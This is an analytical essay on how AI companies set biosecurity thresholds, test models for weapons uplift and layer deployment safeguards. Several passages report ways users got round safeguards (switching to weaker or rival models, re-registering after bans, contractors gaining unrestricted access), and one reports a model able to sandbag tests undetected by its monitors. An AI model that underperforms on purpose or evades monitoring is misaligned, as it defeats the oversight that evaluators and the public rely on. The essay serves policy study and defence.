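OpenAI and Google describe attackers mainly through their thresholds. OpenAI's thresholds refer to novices and experts, while Google's refer to people with low to medium resources. OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology also covers a model that can complete the work itself, in which case the attacker's skill would hardly matter.

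These choices lead to different results for a well-funded state laboratory that wants help designing a new weapon. Such a laboratory fits Anthropic's second threat model and OpenAI's Critical threshold. It does not clearly fit Google's definition, because it has more than medium resources. Google may assume that a state can hire the experts it needs, but Anthropic assumes in its current threshold that even a well-funded team may struggle to do so. If Anthropic is right, Google's definition leaves out an attacker who could gain a great deal from a model.

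### Different attackers call for different safeguards

A classifier works best against a lone novice. Under Anthropic's assumptions, this person has to ask many revealing questions over a long period, so a classifier that blocks most of them could ruin the project even if it misses a few. The novice may also be unable to recognise a wrong answer.

An expert team might need only a few answers, and it can correct the model's mistakes. It can also present its questions as normal research. Much of biology is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge can serve both medicine and weapons, so a classifier that reads only the request may be unable to tell a weapons team from a vaccine laboratory.

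One response is to block many more queries. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it was worried about dual-use capabilities. It cited a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Such broad blocking hinders expert attackers, but it also denies help to legitimate biologists, who far outnumber them. The alternative is to verify users and give trusted scientists more access.

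A state programme may also be able to steal the weights, which would make both classifiers and user checks irrelevant. Anthropic said in February that its security would make theft difficult for most attackers, but not for sophisticated insiders or state-backed attackers, whom it excluded from the claim. For models that could significantly help with new weapons, it recommended that the industry adopt security roughly equal to Security Level 4 on RAND's scale, with the exact level depending on the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible system of rules. thezvi objected in August that Anthropic still treated state attackers as outside the scope of its own security.

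People in trusted roles need vetting because one of them could be an attacker. Some customers need answers that the classifiers would block, so Anthropic gives them exemptions after a manual review. One large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions. Since November 2025, Anthropic has given exemptions to individual employees who need them at large organisations, which leaves fewer accounts for an attacker to exploit. It also looks for leaked credentials, since an attacker could use a trusted customer's account without the customer knowing.

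This route has a precedent. According to thezvi, the August report disclosed that a few contractors had found a way to get unrestricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low.

Vetting and account bans do not work for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer has to consider possible attackers before release because it can't withdraw access later. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes a way to classify these attackers.

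### What Anthropic found on its own platform

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases of possible biological misuse. Anthropic believed that no private company had previously published evidence that its platform may have been misused to develop biological weapons. The users were working scientists, and several had links to state research programmes or institutions. They gained access despite Anthropic's restrictions on where people may use its models. Anthropic banned the accounts it found. It did not claim that the scientists intended harm, and it withheld the names of their countries and institutions.

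In the first case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application in May 2026. The proposed research would have made a virus more harmful. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists and sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the platform's operator, who regained access within days. Claude later gave editorial help with the project's written results.

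In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on a virus with pandemic potential. Classifiers blocked this work on the more capable models, so the researcher used two weaker ones, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these gave limited uplift, mostly routine help with data analysis and study design. That judgement fits the company's February view that models with fewer safeguards added little catastrophic risk, although Anthropic was assessing its own earlier decision.

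Claude was more useful in the third case. A customer of an access reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application for virus research in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, even though the same knowledge could help someone make a virus more dangerous.

The last two cases concerned research on toxins, mostly presented as a search for medicines. In one, a researcher told Claude to describe some of the substances vaguely in official progress reports. In the other, international compliance assessments had already raised concerns about work on the same class of toxins at that location. The classifiers hardly interfered with either project, because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons.

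These users are closer to the expert teams in Anthropic's second threat model, and none resembles the novice in the first. Anthropic had developed the second model less fully and had not extended its classifiers to cover it. The cases also show how hard it is to establish intent. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers who mostly thought their work was basic or defensive science. A scientist may therefore be honest about their purpose and still be working for a weapons programme.

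Novices may still be a threat. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and a novice who asked a few questions and gave up would be much less likely to appear among them. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, but this search could find only users with state links.

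Anthropic did not consider the cases evidence that Claude was contributing to an imminent biological threat. But because of them, it concluded that a classifier alone cannot permit beneficial research while preventing harmful research. It now thinks that programmes for trusted users are the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities.

The same report's findings on cyberattacks are a much closer fit to the idea of a novice with expert-level help. A politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state espionage operator each ran campaigns against multiple victims. Anthropic says each campaign would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Investigators can no longer infer that a sophisticated attack came from a sophisticated group. The same may not happen in biology, because a model can carry out most of the work of a cyberattack, whereas someone making a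 biological weapon still has to work with physical materials.

### Few past attacks, secrecy and missing routes

The hardest problem to fix is that developers have no long record of AI-assisted biological attacks to compare their estimates with. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) argues that analysts have not anticipated many possible catastrophes, and cannot assign a probability to an event they have not imagined. It also warns against inferring future risks only from past experience. This is a problem for Anthropic's practice of giving lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging, though the company makes exceptions where it has specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern.

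Experiments can't fully make up for the missing history. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes substantial uncertainty about AI's effect on catastrophic terrorism, particularly biological terrorism, and contrasts two sources from 2024. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, warned that AI could speed up attackers by helping them work out why their experiments had failed. A study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest found no statistically significant improvement in plans for a biological attack when people used a language model. Both could be right, because a model might add little to a plan but still help an attacker who gets stuck at a later stage. The study is also too old to reveal much about the models of late 2026.

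Terrorism researchers disagree about how quickly attackers will adopt AI. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats?* describes many expected threats as hypothetical and notes that terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. This gives some reason to doubt that a small group would choose a biological weapon, even with good advice from AI. But chatbots are now cheap and easy to use too. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that Boko Haram, a jihadist group based in Nigeria, has already integrated AI into its combat and daily operations. This weakens the idea that terrorists will ignore AI, though it does not show that the group could make a biological weapon.

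Secrecy makes it difficult for outsiders to check a company's reasoning. Anthropic withheld an entire route and parts of several safeguards from its February report. This is reasonable because describing a weakness could help someone exploit it, but outside experts cannot judge whether the missing route is the most dangerous of the eight.

The company's own analysis may also be missing some routes. In the routes Anthropic published, an attacker has to get around its classifiers, and it mentioned failures of the classifiers themselves only as rare events. The August report disclosed that some contractor traffic had run without the biological classifiers for almost a year. Another gap is that Anthropic can't control what happens to a request after Claude refuses it, as with the platform that switched to a competitor's model.

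Whole categories of attack can also receive less attention. Anthropic's Risk Reports do not treat cyberattacks as a main threat model, which thezvi found odd, but a separate Anthropic compliance framework prioritizes offensive cyber operations. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should treat conventional terrorist attacks as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and should hire terrorism experts. Anthropic's September report gives this argument some support. It describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to develop weapons guidance software and test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. Safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. Anthropic has since added classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development.

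A pre-mortem is one way to find routes to misuse that a threat model has missed. Analysts imagine that a disaster has already happened and work backwards to the decisions that could have led to it. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), from the Belfer Center at Harvard's Kennedy School, applies this approach to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack and examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute at different points in a model's life. This view is wider than one company can take of its own products, and could include an attacker who moves between several models.

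The work ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions about how the first such attack may occur. The predictions address the lack of past events by making specific claims that later evidence could prove wrong. Unfortunately, the decisive evidence would be an attack. Until then, the work is more useful for identifying mistakes that developers and governments can still correct. In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, an article in Harvard's own news outlet, Pazzanese (2026) presents the work as a warning that companies must act now.

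## Deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold

The only direct way to find out whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon would be to let a novice try. Companies therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, and someone has to judge whether it shows that the model has crossed the threshold.

### The procedure

Anthropic's policy of May 2025 required staff first to identify the most likely and most serious threat models, and to argue convincingly that they had not left out a substantial risk. They then ran tests meant to give strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Because an attacker might jailbreak or steal the model, they tested versions without safety training, and they had to consider the tools, extra training and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. Drawing out a model's full ability in this way is called elicitation. Finally,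 staff forecast how much the scores might improve before the next round of tests.

Anthropic aimed to finish all this within about a month. Staff put their findings in a Capability Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the model was far enough below the threshold. Before releasing it, they had to share their decision and the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors. The policy did not require either body's approval. OpenAI's leadership likewise makes the final decision.

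Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. A model that fails a rule-out test is too weak to have crossed the threshold, while a model that passes a rule-in test probably has crossed it. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests, because rule-in tests usually need human participants and are much harder to run. Passing a typical test therefore removes one reason to believe that a model is safe, but does not prove that it is dangerous.

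### What each kind of evidence can show

Automated tests are the easiest to repeat, so developers can run them on several versions of a model during training. Some are quizzes, while others require the model to complete a long task with software tools. They show what the model can do on a computer, but not how much of that a person could use. For this reason, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, has argued that a quiz is not enough and that tests need to involve real people.

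In expert probing, specialists question the model for several days and judge how much it would help an attacker. They can notice a fatal mistake in an impressive-looking answer that an automated score might miss. But the method usually has no pass mark, and experts can disagree widely. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026, two chemistry experts considered its help comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while a third scored it 0.

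An uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who have only the internet. Of the available methods, this most closely matches thresholds that depend on uplift, but participants normally write a plan without trying to carry it out. In an early trial with GPT-4, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* found that access raised the accuracy of experts' answers by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale, and students' by 0.25. The larger gain for experts fits poorly with a threat model centred on novices.

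Such trials were still uncommon in mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic, out of seven companies, with running one.

### The "cannot rule out" rule

Anthropic's 2025 policy also required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was sufficiently far below it. The company then had to apply the stronger safeguards and check that the model did not need the next level as well. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipated that uncertainty about whether a model had crossed a threshold might last for a substantial period.

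The rule puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to release the model. Without the rule, the company could go ahead until somebody proved the model was dangerous.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic first used the rule for biology when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. The evidence included an uplift trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The participants came from two contractors, and the consultancy Deloitte graded their plans.

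The control group scored 25 percent on average, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42 percent, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure. The other tests of Opus 4 pointed in different directions:

| Evidence | Mark set by Anthropic | Result for Opus 4 |
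|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Up to 2.8 times is acceptable; 5 times or more adds significant risk | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the threshold out; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72%, allowing five attempts |
| Virology questions with images | Average expert score of 22.1% | Above the mark, as was an earlier model |
| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | Better on 17 of 33 |
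| Four public tests of laboratory knowledge | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
| Probing by Deloitte's biosecurity staff | None | Substantially more risk at some stages, but critical errors remained |

The trial measured an uplift of 2.53 times, which was acceptable by Anthropic's own mark of 2.8, but the company thought the result was too close to that mark to rule the threshold out. The trial's small size supports that caution. Anthropic reported each group's average score with a margin of 13 percentage points, and if the control group had scored 20 percent instead of 25, the uplift would have been 3.15 times. The upper mark of 5 times was impossible to reach, because even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high as the control group's. Anthropic's alternative mark, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also impossible to reach if it means a difference in scores.

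Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote Anthropic's description of the decision as a "precautionary and provisional action", and ask whether companies' tests measure a model's potential to help amateurs. Anthropic was also unsure how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift, and its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model.

### ChatGPT Agent, July 2025

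In June 2025, OpenAI's head of safety systems said the company expected some successors to its o3 model to reach the High threshold in biology (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk*). The concern was that these models would help people repeat what experts already knew how to do, not invent new threats.

The next month, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which could operate a web browser, run code and connect to a user's other data sources. OpenAI treated it as High for biological and chemical risk and activated the matching safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. Within about two months, two competing companies had therefore taken precautions without establishing that their models had crossed a threshold.

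### What the precaution buys and what it costs

The rule's main benefit is that it saves time. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, notes that such experiments can take months to plan and run. A company that waited for the results would have to delay the release or leave its model less protected in the meantime.

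Precaution can also make sense when a model is fairly unlikely to have crossed the threshold. Suppose safeguards would remove 5 units of usefulness, and would prevent 100 units of expected harm if the model had crossed. If the chance that it has crossed is 10 percent, the safeguards prevent 10 units of harm on average and are worth having. At 2 percent they prevent only 2 units, and the company would do better without them. Nobody knows these numbers well, and the amount of harm is the least certain.

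Legitimate users bear much of the burden of safeguards. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, but kept the blocks on dual-use work such as virology. The size of the cut suggests that the original safeguards had stopped much harmless research.

The rule can also weaken the incentive to find out whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing the question once the safeguards are in place. This is a sensible use of staff, but the question can then stay open indefinitely. In September 2026, 16 months after the decision on Opus 4, Anthropic still found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a much stronger model had crossed the threshold for known weapons. If Anthropic never finds out, it will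 also struggle to say when it can safely relax the safeguards.

In cybersecurity, uncertainty about whether a model has crossed the threshold can be resolved quickly. With Astra, OpenAI went within weeks from being unable to rule out Critical cyber capabilities to confirming them. Biology has no test that is as quick and safe.

### Randomised studies of novices

The closest equivalent so far is a trial by the research organisation Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers.

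For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance in a real laboratory. They attempted five tasks that stood in for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people in the group with access to the models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the internet group, which had no access to them. But in the cell culture task, 69 percent of the group with models succeeded, against 55 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

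The researchers then pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that access to models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range is compatible with access moderately reducing the chance of success, having no effect, or more than doubling it.

The trial was too small to settle the question because so few people finished. When planning it, the researchers assumed that 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the group with models would complete the core tasks. In a separate survey, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted 12 and 27 percent. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The errors in these predictions matter beyond this trial because companies also rely on expert judgement when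 they estimate how much a model would help.

The participants' difficulties suggest why good advice from the models did not lead to success. The models often gave wrong answers on a task that required detailed analysis of genetic sequences, and novices would have struggled to notice the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because practical technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. Greater use of the models did not predict success in the cell culture task.

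Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, got very different results from written tests. Novices who could use several leading models consistently did better than novices who had only internet search, and on several benchmarks they beat trained experts. The models' refusals hardly limited the novices' access to the relevant information.

### Do the studies contradict the companies?

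The laboratory trial appears at first to contradict Anthropic's earlier decision to give Claude Opus 4 ASL-3 protections. In Anthropic's own trial, Opus 4 multiplied the scores of written plans by about 2.5. Participants in the laboratory trial could use Opus 4 and other leading models, which together may have multiplied their success by 1.4, or not improved it at all.

Anthropic said only that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, which makes the conflict smaller than it looks. A trial whose results are compatible with a 2.6-fold improvement cannot rule this out either, but it does give good reason to think that trials based on written plans overstate how much a model helps a novice with practical work. OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT Agent was also precautionary, so the same reasoning applies to it.

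The trial also doesn't show that the safeguards are unnecessary now. Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026, six months after the participants had finished, and by then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. They warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, since the models and people's skill in using them will improve. The trial did leave out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder. But it tested only novices, so it provides little evidence about the trained scientists whom Anthropic later found using Claude for worrying research.

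### How companies class their newest models

Anthropic conservatively treats its leading models as having CB-1 capabilities, meaning significant help with known weapons, so the open question is now whether they reach CB-2, the threshold for new weapons. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Mythos 5 might therefore have crossed CB-2 under the wording that Anthropic had replaced in May.

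Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, citing the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. It still restricted access to dual-use biology, as it had for Mythos 5. In practice, this resembles the "cannot rule out" rule, although Anthropic says it determined that the model is below the threshold. *Section 2*, an online summary of part of an earlier system card, reports that the policy now puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on overall risk.

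The newest model, Mythos 5.2, is available to the general public as Fable 5.2, with strong biology safeguards, while approved organisations can apply for the less restricted version (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Mythos 5.2 also stays below CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, and quoted the results of an exercise in which people had 16 hours to complete a difficult research task with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment".

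OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI rates each area separately, so this does not mean Astra is Critical in biology. A model that reaches Google DeepMind's alert threshold needs closer examination but not yet the safeguards, which makes the threshold less demanding than Anthropic's 2025 rule.

### Saturated tests and gradual change

A test is saturated when models score so highly that it can no longer separate a safe model from a dangerous one. The virology questions with images were saturated before Opus 4, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the expert average. Once a rule-out test is saturated, the developer has to find a harder one or rely more on people's judgement.

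Anthropic has increasingly relied on judgement. In a published outside review of the decision on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR found that most of the case depended on the model's failures in exercises run by people. To MCNAIR's knowledge, Anthropic had not introduced a new automated test for CB-2 since May 2026. Human exercises resemble the threat more closely than automated tests do, but they are slow, involve few participants and are hard for outsiders to repeat.

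Gradual improvement makes a threshold crossing harder to detect, because evaluators may approve each small step. In 2025, Anthropic declined to use one set of biology questions as strong evidence because of this "frog-boiling effect". Eighteen months later, Mowshowitz wrote that "the frog continues to boil" and asked Anthropic to specify what result would have triggered CB-2. Without a stated trigger, a critic cannot tell whether a bad result would have changed the decision.

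### Weak elicitation

A low score may reflect poor testing rather than a weak model. On the biology questions just mentioned, Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but scored 0.81 when Anthropic counted the best of 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic considered the average more realistic, because an attacker would not know which answer was correct. That argument is convincing for a novice, but less so for the expert teams this test was about, who could discard many of the bad answers.

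Safety training can also hide what a model can do. Anthropic ran parts of its biology testing for Mythos 5.1 on an earlier version without safeguards, because the final version tended to refuse. Even the earlier version occasionally refused or underperformed, though Anthropic believed this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform in tests without its monitors detecting it, mostly in experiments where the model had been instructed to evade monitoring. This shows that Astra is able to sandbag undetected, but not that it tends to. Even so, a low score combined with a monitor that flags nothing unusual is now weaker evidence that a model is below the threshold.

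### A released system stronger than the one tested

Companies often test one version of a model and release another. On one of the long virology tasks, Anthropic found that the final versions of its Claude 4 models did better than the versions without safeguards that it had tested. The uplift trial for Sonnet 4 also used an earlier version that was probably less capable. Anthropic did not expect further testing to change its decision, but both differences would make the released models seem less dangerous than they were.

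New tools can have a similar effect after release. OpenAI published Astra's system card on 3 September 2026 and added an appendix on 29 September for "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A model that can work continuously and use other software may help someone more than the same model in a chat window. OpenAI took this into account when it classified the whole ChatGPT Agent launch, including its browser and other tools.

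Outsiders can improve a model with their own tools and training, so Anthropic's 2025 policy required a margin for improvements that a moderately resourced group could make in the months after testing, including to a stolen copy. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that estimating these improvements was "very difficult given the state of research today".

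## Choosing the deployment safeguards a threshold requires

Once a company treats a model as having crossed a threshold, it has to choose safeguards that fit the attackers in its threat model. OpenAI's 2025 framework divides this work into three steps. Staff first identify the plausible ways people could use the released model to cause severe harm. They then choose safeguards against each one. Finally, they decide how to measure each safeguard's effect and how well it must perform.

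For example, the novice in Anthropic's threat model for known weapons might ask the model directly, disguise the questions, use a published jailbreak, or open a new account after a ban. Training the model to refuse should stop most direct questions, and a classifier should catch many of the disguised ones. The company also needs staff who quickly find and fix published jailbreaks, and identity checks to stop banned users from opening new accounts. If it overlooks a route, it may leave that route unprotected.

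*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which test results led directly to safeguards. Before a model's release, 527 people without specialist knowledge wrote attack plans, and 67 experts assessed the plans. The developer then trained the model on examples targeting the kinds of help the study had found, and updated its content moderation. When researchers repeated the assessment, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds they had set in advance.

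That result is encouraging but limited, because a volunteer may give up after a refusal that a determined attacker would get around. OpenAI's framework calls rerunning capability tests on a safeguarded model a "flawed approach" and favours assessing each safeguard separately.

### What the ASL-3 standard required

Under ASL-2, its baseline standard, Anthropic aimed to make misuse less common by training its models to avoid harmful answers, enforcing its usage rules, running automated detection and paying people who reported universal jailbreaks. The ASL-3 Deployment Standard in version 2 of the policy was stricter and required safeguards that could withstand "persistent attempts" to misuse the dangerous capability.

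Anthropic set seven criteria for its deployment safeguards. It had to argue convincingly that it had mapped the threats and the ways an attacker could misuse the deployed model. It had to build "defense in depth", meaning layers of safeguards that each catch attempts the others miss. It also had to show through red-teaming that attackers with realistic access and resources were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. "Consistently" allows for an occasional harmful answer, which is reasonable if an attacker needs dozens of them but much less so if one is enough.

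Two more criteria dealt with failures after release. Anthropic had to find and fix jailbreaks before they meaningfully increased anyone's ability to cause a catastrophe. It also had to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted level of risk, and review that evidence regularly. If the company chose the evidence afterwards, it could more easily explain away a bad sign.

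The remaining criteria covered trusted users and partners that ran the model on their own systems. Anthropic could offer trusted users a version of the model with fewer safeguards, but only if other controls gave equivalent assurance. For partners' systems, Anthropic had to document how the model would still meet the standard, because otherwise an attacker could look for the partner with the weakest protections.

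Anthropic set no pass mark for red-teaming because it reasoned that the right mark depends partly on how well a company monitors its traffic and how fast it can respond to a jailbreak. This lets strong monitoring make up for a classifier that red-teamers sometimes defeat. As a result, two companies could also follow the same standard and accept very different test results.

### OpenAI's and Google's lists

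OpenAI groups its safeguards for High models under three claims it might make. The first is robustness, meaning that a malicious user cannot get dangerous help from the model. The second is usage monitoring, meaning that OpenAI will stop or catch a malicious user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. The third is trust-based access, meaning that the people with access will not use the model in a way that risks severe harm.

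Robustness can come from refusal training, removing dangerous knowledge, or techniques that alter the model's internal activity while it runs. For usage monitoring, OpenAI lists automated scanning, human investigators, bans, and contact with law enforcement. Trust-based access includes identity checks, gradual release to larger groups, and limits on how much each user can do. OpenAI gives all of these as examples and does not promise to use any particular one.

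OpenAI's framework requires "one or more" of the three claims to cover each known route to severe harm. Under this wording, the company could rely entirely on vetting its customers and let the model answer their questions freely. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard ruled this out for general release by requiring several layers of safeguards.

OpenAI has also combined layers of safeguards. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists those it used when it released GPT-5 under the High threshold for biology and chemistry: training in refusals and "safe completion" (giving as much help as is safe), real-time classifiers, action against accounts, and identifiers for people who use the model through other companies' software. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) applies defence in depth throughout a model's life. The company contains models in isolated environments during research, tests and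 monitors them during internal use, and adds protections against large-scale misuse when it releases them.

Google's framework lists fewer possible safeguards: safety training, monitoring, account moderation, detection and repair of jailbreaks, user verification, and rewards for people who report flaws. It describes the process for developing and assessing safeguards in more detail than the safeguards themselves. Staff develop and test a set of safeguards, then assess the remaining risk, considering factors such as the size of the release and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. A small private release might therefore need less protection than a public one.

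This flexibility makes public explanation more important, because the framework alone does not show what protects a given model. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an essay written when companies had only begun to rely on these protections, compared their safeguards for biology. According to the essay, OpenAI, and especially Anthropic, had published a reasonable outline and decent evidence. Google DeepMind used classifiers too, but its report contained almost no information about them.

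### What each layer is meant to catch

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, groups current practice into five kinds of safeguard. Filtering the training data and training the model further afterwards change the model itself, while monitoring and access control apply when people use it. The fifth is testing before release, which GovAI counts as a safeguard because the results help developers decide on release conditions and design the other protections.

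**Training data filtering** removes dangerous material before the model can learn from it. It is one of the few safeguards that might still help after someone steals the weights, since the stolen model lacks the dangerous knowledge. In its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes methods that limit a model's knowledge as common for language models and increasingly common for specialised biological tools.

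However, *Position* (2026) notes that a model can still produce the filtered information if someone trains it further or supplies the material in a request. Expert attackers may already have the relevant papers. Changing the filter also requires expensive retraining, so filtering is poorly suited to threats that emerge after release. *Position* also warns that censors could use the same methods.

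Developers can instead try to remove specific knowledge from a trained model, which is called unlearning. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) lists several open questions, including whether the knowledge can come back and whether the removal would hold if an attacker retrained the model.

**Trained refusal** handles plain requests for dangerous help. It works wherever the model runs and needs no separate system. But the same model both interprets the request and determines whether to answer, so a jailbreak that makes it misinterpret the request can also defeat the refusal. Companies therefore add protections outside the model.

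Anthropic's design would combine these outer protections in four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring, and detecting and fixing jailbreaks. Anthropic published it as a non-binding plan in October 2024, seven months before it first released a model with ASL-3 protections.

**Real-time classifiers** check both the user's request and the model's answer. In Anthropic's plan, the classifier that reads the answer updates its score as the model writes, so it can interrupt a dangerous answer partway through. This helps when an innocent-looking request leads to a dangerous answer. The main constraint is speed, because every user has to wait for the check.

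**Later review** allows closer scrutiny because nobody is waiting for the result. Anthropic planned to have a small, cheap model scan the traffic and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. At the time, it suggested Claude 3 Haiku for the first model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the second. Monitoring can still be expensive. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20 percent.

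Reviewing conversations afterward can catch a user who keeps asking dangerous questions, though it can't undo the answers already given. Suppose review has a 5 percent chance of catching each dangerous exchange, independently of the others. An attacker who needs 50 answers then has a 92 percent chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), while one who needs three has a 14 percent chance. Even weak monitoring may therefore work against Anthropic's novice, who needs many answers, but an expert team that needs only a few could finish before anyone noticed.

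**Jailbreak response** deals with attacks that have already succeeded. When Anthropic learns of one from outside researchers or sees signs of one in later review, it retrains its classifiers on the new method and tests them again, so findings from one layer can improve another. If the repair takes time, Anthropic planned to reinforce the model's instructions in the meantime. Human reviewers would handle unclear cases.

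**Account enforcement** stops people from trying again after the company has identified them. A ban achieves little if the person can return under another name. After Anthropic banned the operator of a platform used by life scientists in 2026, the operator did this within days. OpenAI's list therefore includes identity checks strong enough to stop a banned person from creating accounts at scale.

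**Access control** means setting who can use which model and with which safeguards. Anthropic planned to keep its standard safeguards in place for the general public and adjust them only for vetted partners, considering how trustworthy the partner was and whether the intended use was beneficial.

The benefit of combining layers depends on how often they fail on the same requests. If trained refusal misses 20 percent of dangerous requests, a classifier misses 10 percent, and their failures are unrelated, only 2 percent will get past both. But if the classifier misses half of the requests that get past the model, 10 percent will get past both, and adding the classifier helps much less than its own miss rate would suggest.

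The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current safeguards as useful but imperfect, and identifies limited evidence of how well they work in real-world use as a key challenge for policymakers. It also finds that developers differ widely in how much they disclose. The Frontier Model Forum declined to recommend an ideal combination of safeguards because researchers are still learning how to measure resistance to new attacks. For now, companies have to choose safeguards partly by reasoning about which attackers they expect.

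### Which attackers the layers address

The policies say little about which layer is meant for which attacker. Most assign a whole set of safeguards to a capability threshold and mention the attacker in the threshold's definition. The table includes only pairings the companies have published.

| Threat actor | Company and policy | Safeguards named |
|---|---|---|
| People with basic technical backgrounds who want CBRN weapons | Anthropic, 2025 | The full ASL-3 Deployment Standard |
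| State weapons programmes with moderate resources and expert teams | Anthropic, 2025 | An expected ASL-4 standard, not yet defined |
| Trusted users whose safeguards Anthropic has reduced | Anthropic, 2025 | Vetting, secure access, monitoring, logs and incident response |
| Novices who want to create known biological or chemical threats | OpenAI, 2025 | Robustness, usage monitoring or trust-based access |
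| Professional hackers who automate and scale up attacks | OpenAI, 2025 | Robustness, usage monitoring or trust-based access |
| Banned users who try to return | OpenAI, 2025 | Identity checks |
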